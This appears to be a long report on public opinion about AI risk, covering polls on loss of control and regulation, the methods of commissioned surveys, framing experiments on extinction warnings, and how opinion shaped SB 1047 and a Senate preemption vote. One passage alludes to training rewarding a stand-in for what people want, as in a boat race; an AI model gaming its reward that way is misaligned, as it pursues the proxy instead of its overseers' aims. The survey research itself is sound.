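Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent can agree that AI "could" threaten humanity, and might also report being concerned, but probably not strongly worried. The high figures therefore count people who accept the possibility, while the low ones come closer to counting people who are troubled by it. None of the five figures measures how likely people think the outcome is.

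In 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at Oxford, published a survey that asked 2,000 American adults how likely various global risks were. Each person was shown five risks drawn at random from a list of fifteen and estimated the chance of each within ten years (GovAI, *Appendix B*). About 28 percent put the chance of widespread harm from AI above 60 percent, while 62 percent did so for large cyber attacks. Only synthetic biology ranked as less likely than AI, and AI ranked last for severity of harm.

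In the same survey, 41 percent supported developing AI and 22 percent opposed it, while the rest took neither side or did not know. Yet 84 percent agreed that AI "requires careful management". People already wanted AI to be controlled before ChatGPT was released, even though they thought it less dangerous than a recession.

### Other worries about AI

Loss of control is rarely people's most common worry about AI. Both CBS News and Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that more Americans worry about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting by itself. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 67 percent of 4,446 adults expected consequences that "people will ultimately not be able to control", while 71 percent were concerned about permanent job losses. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) adds that 77 percent of the same group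 worried about political chaos. When a pollster for a Washington think tank made voters choose between economic disruption and loss of human control, they leaned towards economic disruption as the bigger concern, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*.

Rankings of fears depend on which fears a survey asks about. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reported that AI had entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time, in Chapman University's yearly survey. About half of the 1,221 adults surveyed feared AI's effects on politics and on the economy. But Chapman had never asked this kind of question about AI before, so the survey can't show whether the fears are new.

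People also mix these worries together. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then mentioned *The Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. A pollster asking him about human control would record one answer for all three thoughts.

### What people know

Surveys mostly measure knowledge of AI by asking people to rate their own. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans consider themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. In CBS News (2025), 67 percent said they had a good understanding of what it is. Quinnipiac used a different scale in March 2026, and only 45 percent said they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount", while 34 percent chose "just some". The word "somewhat" probably explains much of the gap between Gallup and Quinnipiac, since people who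 know a little can choose it without exaggerating.

Attitudes to AI vary with how much people say they know about it. In Quinnipiac's survey, half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the people who knew hardly anything were also the least enthusiastic, with 54 percent not excited at all, compared with 36 percent of those who said they knew a great deal. These figures do not support the idea that people fear AI because they have not learned about it. They also do not show that learning about AI causes alarm, since people who already worry may read more about it.

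GovAI showed 493 people a list of technologies and asked which use AI. Some 64 percent picked social robots and 63 percent picked virtual assistants such as Siri, but only 36 percent picked Google Search and 28 percent picked recommendations on Netflix or Amazon. At that time, many people thought of AI as a machine that talks or moves, and overlooked the software that was already sorting their information. ChatGPT has surely changed how people think of AI, though perhaps only by adding chatbots to what they already had in mind.

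Annenberg, Gallup and Quinnipiac do not report asking people how developers train a model or what "alignment" means, which is a serious gap. People who believe that engineers write a chatbot's answers in advance will blame a harmful answer on a careless or malicious employee, and may reasonably think that a stricter boss would fix it. They would have reason to doubt this if they knew that training rewards a stand-in for what people want, as in the boat race. People with and without this knowledge may both tell a pollster that AI should stay under human control, but a single multiple-choice question about where a chatbot's answers come from would separate them.

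### Opinions made up on the spot

People asked about an unfamiliar subject often give an answer out of politeness, or to get to the next question. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who noticed in the 1960s that many Americans gave different answers to the same policy question from one interview to the next, with no sign that they had reconsidered it.

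Annenberg interviewed the same people twice, which allows a check of this kind. For each question, it calculated the correlation between people's answers in the two waves, where 1 means the first answer perfectly predicts the second and 0 means it doesn't help predict it. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for building data centres nearby. It was only 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month, which is a matter of fact rather than opinion. Opinions about AI's impact were therefore about as steady as reports of behaviour, so most people cannot have been inventing them each time.

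That reassurance has limits. The figure for expected impact leaves out about 150 of the 1,241 people interviewed twice, mostly because they were unsure in one wave or the other. Annenberg also gives no correlation for its question on regulation and did not ask about losing control of AI.

When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, 33 percent were not sure, while only 1 percent were unsure whether the government had done too little. Some of this difference may come from the questionnaire's layout. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that some of its questions show "not sure" as an option, and people choose it much more readily when they can see it. But people may also know they want more regulation before they know who should provide it.

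Other polls also suggest that public views on who should oversee AI are weakly held. When Fox News asked registered voters in December 2025, they split between the technology industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent). The Future of Life Institute offered a different list of options, and international scientific organisations came first. With results this varied, a politician can probably find a poll that supports a particular regulator.

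### Party and age

More Democrats than Republicans want AI restrained, but majorities of both usually do. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little. That gap may be wider because a Republican is in the White House and some respondents may be judging the president as well as the policy. The parties are closer on whether they are concerned at all. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, though many more Democrats were very concerned.

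Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. When AP-NORC asked which party people trust more on the issue, 23 percent named the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither.

Young adults have become the most pessimistic age group on several measures. Gallup found that 47 percent of people aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024. In Annenberg's summer wave, 47 percent of that age group expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 30 percent of people aged 65 and over.

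Young adults' pessimism about AI is surprising because they use it more than older adults do, and people who use AI more tend to think better of it. In Annenberg's survey, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a bad effect, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. Some other concern must outweigh familiarity for young adults. Jobs are the obvious candidate, since 81 percent of the youngest generation in Quinnipiac's survey expected AI to reduce job opportunities, the highest share of any generation.

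### Trust in companies and governments

Many people who want AI kept under control also distrust those who might control it. Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans, and 20 percent of those under 30, trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. In May 2026, 78 percent of respondents told CBS News (2026) that AI companies are trying to give themselves more power. But 71 percent of the same respondents thought the companies were also trying to make scientific and medical advances, so opinion was not entirely hostile.

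Americans have little more confidence in government than in companies. Two-thirds told CBS News in the same survey that they doubt government policy will ensure the appropriate use of AI, and AP-NORC found that 67 percent disapprove of how Trump has handled AI. People who want government control therefore seem to want it partly because they think companies would be worse.

Americans resemble people elsewhere in wanting AI regulated. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a study by the accounting firm KPMG in which 71 percent of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation necessary. Countries differed much more in their confidence that government could regulate AI. Confidence in the United States (49 percent) was typical of rich democracies such as Japan (47 percent) and Britain (45 percent), but lower than in Singapore (60 percent), India (70 percent) and China (86 percent). The Chinese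 figure needs particular caution, because people may hesitate to criticise their government to a stranger. All of these figures are also old, since KPMG surveyed people in the autumn of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release.

Ipsos (2026) reports in its AI Monitor that a strong majority of people around the world use AI tools even though they do not always trust them. This weakens the argument that customers who keep using a model approve of its values.

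### How to read a commissioned poll

Organisations with a stake in the debate pay for many of the surveys that journalists quote. Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google, and the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey shortly before it called for a ban on superintelligence. Sponsors choose the questions, although this does not make the results false. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours a cautious approach, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The report's best-known finding is that 86 percent want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems.

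For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50 percent, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). For AIPI's survey of 1,007 people, this gives ±3.1 percentage points, but AIPI reports ±4.2 because the responses are weighted. If too few young men answer, for example, the pollster counts each one more heavily, so the result depends more on a few individuals. The formula gives ±4.2 for a sample of about 540, so the survey is only as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

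AIPI deserves credit for reporting the larger margin of error, because it allows for weighting. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report of the Future of Life Institute's survey, gives a margin of ±2.2 points for 2,000 interviews. That is the margin for a simple random sample, even though the pollster weighted the results. Annenberg also allows for weighting, and reports ±3.5 points for 1,320 interviews instead of the ±2.7 that a simple random sample would give.

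However, the margin of error does not account for how AIPI found its respondents. They belonged to online panels that anybody can volunteer to join, whereas Annenberg uses a panel based on random selection. Volunteers may differ from other voters in ways that weighting by age, education or past vote cannot correct. AIPI answers that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, but YouGov also relies on volunteers, so the two could share a bias.

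AIPI's results by age give some reason for concern because they conflict with those of other surveys. AIPI found that worry about AI rises from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those aged 65 and over, whereas Annenberg, Gallup and AP-NORC all found young people more negative. AIPI asked a different question and surveyed likely voters, who are not typical of young adults, which may explain part of the difference. But Fox News also interviewed voters, and it too found those under 30 more cautious than those over 65.

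Most of AIPI's policy questions asked people to choose between two options. This is a sensible way to make people weigh alternatives, but the results depend heavily on which alternative is offered. Voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but support for the ban fell to 21 percent when the other option was mandatory safety standards. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that most voters would temporarily ban more powerful AI or that only about a fifth would. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, but the wording favored the standards. That option included a promise to prevent bioweapons and loss of human control, while the "no regulation" option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, a position few people would defend, even among opponents of new AI laws.

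Some of the report's headings overstate its results. According to one chart's heading, every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but elsewhere in the report, 61 percent of Republicans support government-led safety standards and 49 percent support coordinating standards with allies. Only about 339 Republicans took part, so a result near 50 percent for them could be off by about 7 points either way.

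AIPI asked voters to agree or disagree that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, rather than choose between opposing statements. 86 percent agreed, 6 percent disagreed and 9 percent were not sure. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, especially when agreeing has no consequences for them. In GovAI's survey, 84 percent said that AI requires careful management and 82 percent said the same about robots, so such agreement may depend little on the subject. Respondents do not agree with everything, though. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), only 39.7 percent agreed that using AI in science would let people control nature in ways they should not.

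AIPI's wording did not create the preference for caution, since pollsters without a campaign to support have found majorities in the same direction. Quinnipiac reported in September that 86 percent support independent safety standards for AI companies. The match with AIPI's 86 percent is a coincidence, because AIPI asked about a switch rather than standards. Fox News set a harder test by including a tradeoff. It asked 1,001 voters, drawn at random from a voter file, to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development.

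AIPI's poll does not show how many people would support a specific off switch. AIPI acknowledges that its question did not specify a mechanism, which could range from withdrawing customers' access to cutting the power to a data centre. AIPI also did not say who would operate the switch or what would stop working. Some of the 86 percent might hesitate if the switch shut down a system that their hospital depended on, or if the president could use it against a company he disliked.

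## How does the way the risk is described change what people believe and support?

People who read about an AI catastrophe become somewhat more likely to believe that one could happen, and they seem to worry about present harms as much as before. Warnings about jobs, children or the environment appear better at getting people to act. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on framing, which present the same issue with different emphases. Researchers usually asked for opinions right after the message, so they know more about first reactions than about lasting ones.

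### Why some risks weigh more than their statistics suggest

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a study in which Americans judged 30 activities and technologies, including swimming and nuclear power. People gave more weight than death tolls would suggest to risks they dreaded, which seemed uncontrollable and could kill many at once, and to risks that were new, hard to observe or poorly understood by scientists. When researchers repeated the study almost 40 years later, the ranking of risks had barely changed, and dread influenced people's judgments more.

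Slovic reported in 1987 that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The members thought nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they were thinking about a possible disaster, which yearly death counts leave out.

An AI system that escapes human control appears to have both qualities. Yet Americans surveyed by GovAI before ChatGPT's release rated AI as less dangerous than most other global risks. People may not dread a risk until it seems real to them, which depends partly on what others tell them. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why hazards that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern. It proposes that psychological, social and cultural processes can strengthen or weaken the response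 to an event, as warnings from company leaders may have done with the break-in at Hugging Face.

This research undermines the "deficit model", the view that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks facts and would agree if it had them. In 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that Americans who knew the most science were the most divided over climate change, along the lines of their cultural outlook, and were not the most worried about it. When researchers varied the amount of technical detail in a news story about a risk, they found no direct effect on readers' alarm.

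With AI, it is also unclear which experts the public should agree with, because researchers disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a survey about this disagreement.

### Do stories about extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that the warnings distract people from harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

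Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

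Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the answers of people who had read about extinction differed from the control group's.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Difference | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
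| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four of the 69 tests would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The researchers therefore set a stricter threshold for each result.

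The clearest effect is about a quarter of a step on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests distraction. It narrowly missed the stricter standard and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In every group of that third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

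People rated the two kinds of harm as about equally significant if they occurred, although human extinction would be worse than biased software. This suggests some caution about the scales, because people may have given a high number to anything that sounded bad, which would make a change in their priorities harder to detect.

Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence that warnings of extinction do not make individual readers care much less about present harms, but the warnings could still distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A reader can worry about two dangers at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends its week on superintelligence has to postpone other work. Testing whether warnings distract institutions would require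 records of budgets and committee time before and after a wave of warnings.

### Which subjects move people to act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or calling their representatives. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

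This method forces people to choose, so it separates messages that might all score well if people rated them one at a time. But one message always ranks last, even if they are all persuasive. There was no control group, and three messages cannot represent every way of describing extinction. For example, a single unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health. The researchers' focus groups also complicate the result for jobs, because people cared a lot about their work but rarely connected a threat to it with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

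A British experiment came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores rank the harms and are not percentages of readers moved to act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

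The six American themes did not include environmental harm, which is one reason not to treat either ranking as complete. Both studies still ranked extinction last, although they used different methods in different countries. The people behind them hoped to help campaigners. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promised evidence that advocates could use, but it also warned that messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it.

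The forum post finds the same pattern in real campaigns. About 300 people attended a February 2026 protest in London by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because signing a petition is much easier than joining a march. The Pennsylvania petitioners also had a particular building to oppose and a local decision to influence.

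Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction do badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Their test did not separate these explanations. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* gives some support to the last one. It describes a comparison of several stories about AI risk, in which the most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports, so a story may not have to be true to feel close to people's lives. Campaigners who use this finding will have to make clear which events have happened and which are only possible.

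Present harms and catastrophe can also appear in the same message. The research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to the break-in at Hugging Face, and ending with catastrophe. The advice is plausible, but the firm did not randomly assign groups to hear the same points in different orders, so the tests cannot show that the order made a difference.

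### Wording, messengers and rival messages

Some critics think that describing AI in human terms misleads people, for instance when a journalist writes that a model "thinks". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages to read about chatbots' underlying models or about recommendation systems. Some read a version with human-like descriptions and others a version without them. The human-like descriptions had little or no effect on readers' views about losing control of AI, jobs or AI's overall effect on society.

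Another 97 people read articles on the catastrophic dangers of AI, and their opinions did shift substantially. They also began to describe chatbots in more human terms. A text's claims about AI therefore seem to matter more than whether it uses human-like verbs, at least after one sitting. However, Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test on the articles, which removed 38 of 200 people from one group but only 3 of 100 from the group that read the warnings. As a result, the remaining groups may have differed in more than what they read.

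There is less evidence about who should deliver a warning. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which messages about agreement among scientists increased support. The theory is that people who learn that scientists agree will adjust their own beliefs, and then their view of what to do. A message claiming that scientists agree on the probability of extinction would be untrue. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that messages about jobs and children worked better when they described a risk than when they appealed to consensus.

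A proper test of whether the author's identity matters would put the names of a scientist, a company head and an official on the same text, and show each version to a different group. Comparing a scientist's article with an executive's would not isolate the author's effect, because the articles would also differ in content. The low trust in AI companies suggests that an executive would be the least persuasive, but one who warns about his own product may seem more believable because the warning could cost him money.

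Opponents of caution commonly reply that China will win if the United States slows down. The AI Policy Institute and Fox News ran polls that asked voters to choose between caution and an alternative. These polls show what people prefer when they see both sides, but not whether hearing about China changes their minds. Testing that would take an experiment in which some people read only the warning, others only the reply, and others both.

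How long the effects last is just as uncertain. Hoes and Gilardi questioned people only once, and Hou and colleagues questioned people in the same session as the reading. Research on other political issues suggests the effects may fade. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2010 that when rival messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the first had decayed. So a warning that moves opinion by a quarter of a step may matter little by election day unless people keep hearing it.

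### Do warnings of extinction inform, advertise or discourage?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with a moderator who raised counterarguments. On average, respondents put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5 percent beforehand and 56.9 percent afterwards. The median rose much more, from 50 to 70 percent, partly because respondents chose from seven broad ranges. Most respondents did not change their answer.

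Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered it. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to hear about the book, and the two researchers were the speaker and the moderator. People may have felt some pressure to agree with a talk they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll.

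None of this shows that the audience became better informed. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 percent to a similar question. The Harvard audience's estimate started far above that and rose further. The audience could be right and the researchers wrong, but a higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate. A better test would be to ask people, before and after a warning, why a system might pursue the wrong goal or what evidence would count against the danger.

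Some evidence also supports the suspicion that warnings work as advertising. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it, and a reputation for power might help companies sell AI. But the warnings would work as advertising only if they also made people keener to use or invest in AI, or more trusting of the company giving the warning. Neither the headline experiments nor the Harvard survey measured this. Experiments on readers also can't show whether executives intend their warnings as advertising.

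The third claim is that warnings make people give up. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to avoid presenting harm as inevitable and to explain how people can design AI to serve the public. Fatalism could explain why warnings of extinction did poorly in the two tests of action, but there are simpler explanations. Some people may not have believed the warning, and others may have cared more about issues closer to their own lives.

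An experiment with 1,200 Americans gives more direct evidence. A fearful message about AI's existential risk raised people's sense of danger the most, while a hopeful one increased support for regulation more, partly by strengthening their belief that regulation would work. The fearful message also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development, and readers of either message were more likely than a control group to look for more information. Reading one frightening text therefore does not seem to make people give up, though reading such texts for years might.

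A warning may change what people believe without increasing their support for a policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who consider AI a high risk are more in favour of regulating it, as are people who know more about it. This correlation does not prove that raising someone's sense of risk would raise their support, because people who already favour regulation may be more inclined to see danger.

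### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Experts sometimes leave out their doubts because they fear people will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website. The researchers added uncertainty to news-style texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration, either in words or as a numerical range. The numerical range had only a minor effect on trust. People's existing beliefs influenced whether they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

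Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, which used COVID-19 figures and 10,519 participants. Giving a range may have made people trust the number slightly less, but it did not affect their trust in the source. A scientist who expects to speak to the public again therefore loses little by being open about uncertainty.

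Not everyone reacts this way. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental risk in which 25 to 49 percent of participants took a risk estimate given as a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

These findings apply less directly to forecasts of an AI catastrophe. A COVID-19 statistic estimates a quantity with a true value, and better data can narrow the range, whereas a probability of extinction is a personal judgement about an event without precedent. Giving that probability as 4 to 6 percent would mislead people because it would look like a measurement.

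### Rewriting an expert estimate

A claim in this form is common in public debate:

> Experts say there is a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

The figure of 5 percent matches the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares give the exact question and results, which make a more accurate version possible:

> In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, with no time limit. At least half answered 5 percent or less, but the average was about 16 percent because some gave much higher figures. These estimates are personal judgements. Governments could require independent safety tests before companies release the most capable models, though nobody knows how much this would reduce the risk.

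The phrase "wipe out humanity" in the original sentence covers only extinction, while the researchers' 5 percent also includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. The survey question does not separate the two outcomes, so the share belonging to each is unknown.

The same percentage can describe very different dangers depending on the time span. If the risk were the same every year, a 5 percent chance over ten years would mean about 1 in 200 each year, while 5 percent over a century would mean about 1 in 2,000. The survey question gave no period, so an honest description of the result would say so. Adding "this century" would make the description clearer but would attribute to the researchers something they did not say.

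"1,321 AI researchers" replaces "experts" because readers need to know what kind of experts they are. They know how AI works, but that does not make them good at forecasting its effects on the world. The date also matters because AI models have become much more capable since 2023.

Reporting both the median and the average shows that researchers disagree. If five researchers answered 1, 2, 5, 12 and 60 percent, the median would be 5 and the average 16, the same figures as in the survey. A reader who saw only the median would not learn that one researcher answered 60 percent. Reporting only the average would be just as misleading, since four of the five gave a lower figure.

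The last sentence gives readers something they could support, which the experiment on hope and fear suggests is useful. It does not promise that the tests would work, because safety testing has become harder to do reliably. It also makes clear that the outcome depends partly on what people do. The researchers surveyed were not told whether to assume that governments would act, so some may have given a low figure because they expected governments to step in. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their figures and the researchers' are answers to somewhat different questions. A news story that compares them should explain this.

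## Does public opinion change what governments do about AI?

Public opinion has changed how American politicians treat data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. It has had much less effect on laws about the safety of the models. Two thirds of Americans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, yet by early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Political scientists have long argued about how often majorities get what they want, and three of their theories offer different explanations for this gap.

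### Three theories of when opinion matters

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that people ask for more of a policy when they have less of it than they want, and ask less as the government supplies it. In symbols:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the level of policy that people prefer, P is the level they have, and R is their remaining demand for more. Wlezien measured R as the share of Americans who said the government spent too little on something minus the share who said it spent too much. He could not observe P* directly, so for defence he used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a rough proxy. Between 1977 and 1991, demand for more spending on defence and on a set of social programmes fell when Congress provided more money and rose when it provided less.

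Suppose people want AI rules with a strictness of 7 on a ten-point scale, and current rules have a strictness of 2. Demand for stricter rules is the difference, 5. A law that raises strictness to 5 cuts demand to 2, although nobody has changed their mind. If a frightening incident then raises the preferred level to 8, demand rises to 3. Polls that ask whether the government has done too little measure only this demand. If the share answering "too little" falls after a new law, the public may be bored, as Downs might suspect, or it may have got some of what it wanted. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent said too much, so demand was 60 points by Wlezien's measure.

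The thermostatic model also requires governments to respond to public opinion. Politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to respond, but Wlezien (1996), in *Dynamics of Representation*, argued that they will do so reliably only if the public notices what they decide. He expected this to happen where policy is clearly defined and salient, meaning that the issue matters to people compared with other issues, whatever their opinion on it. A defence budget is a single figure that newspapers report every year, whereas AI policy is a mixture of state laws, executive orders and company promises, so few people can tell whether it became stricter last year.

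In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached the bleaker conclusion that average citizens' views had almost no separate effect on American policy once they allowed for the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. Business groups had nearly twice as much influence as mass-membership groups. Change was difficult in any case, since even proposals with 80 percent support became policy only about 43 percent of the time.

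Other researchers, including Wlezien, later pointed out that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine in ten of those proposals. When the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53 percent of the time. The finding about interest groups is more relevant to AI, where a few wealthy companies face a loosely organised public.

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can cost thousands of people their jobs, but the public rarely follows the rules, so parties and legislatures mostly leave the subject to organised managers. His thesis, quoted in Morgan and Ibsen's *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (2021), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". An article in American Affairs describes supporting evidence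 from Mark Smith, who examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, because issues that unite business often also attract voters' attention.

Wlezien's theory predicts that AI regulation will tighten as public demand for it rises, provided people can see what the government is doing. Gilens and Page would expect organised interests to decide the outcome, regardless of public opinion. Culpepper would expect companies to win while few voters are following the issue, and to start losing once politicians risk being voted out over AI. The last two predictions are hard to tell apart when companies disagree with each other, as they do about AI.

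### A veto in California and a 99–1 vote in the Senate

In 2024 Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, proposed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and to keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue those who broke the rules and caused serious harm. The legislature passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

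Three polls by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that support for the bill among Californians rose from 59 percent in July to 70 percent in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published a poll in which 28 percent were in favour and 46 percent against. Its question mentioned a new state agency and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups. Few respondents can have known much about the bill beforehand, so both pollsters largely measured reactions to their own descriptions. Newsom had little reason to think many voters would remember a veto.

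This fits Culpepper's theory well. Gilens and Page can also explain the veto, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, but organised interests were divided. Musk supported it, and Anthropic wrote after some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom objected that a rule based on a model's cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and would give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a lighter law, also by Wiener, that requires developers to publish how they manage serious risks. Under Wlezien's theory, this could count as a late and partial response to public demand, but the theory is difficult to refute because any later law could count as a response.

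Companies fared worse in Congress in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws from a tax and spending bill. The House had passed the bill with the ban included. The ban was a form of preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, but Congress offered no national rules to replace them. Polls found that most voters opposed the ban.

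The margin overstates the strength of opposition to the ban. Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican. She then abandoned the deal, and once the ban was sure to fail, Cruz voted to remove it. The ban's opponents were also well organised, and included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and many child-safety groups, so the result does not contradict Gilens and Page's findings.

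Those opponents also had the advantage of defending existing laws. Keeping policy as it was had suited the companies in California, whereas in the Senate it suited the states. The two votes therefore reflect the difficulty of changing policy as much as public opinion. Efforts to block state AI laws continued after the Senate defeat. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, which needed no vote in Congress, telling the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court.

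### The campaign money of 2026

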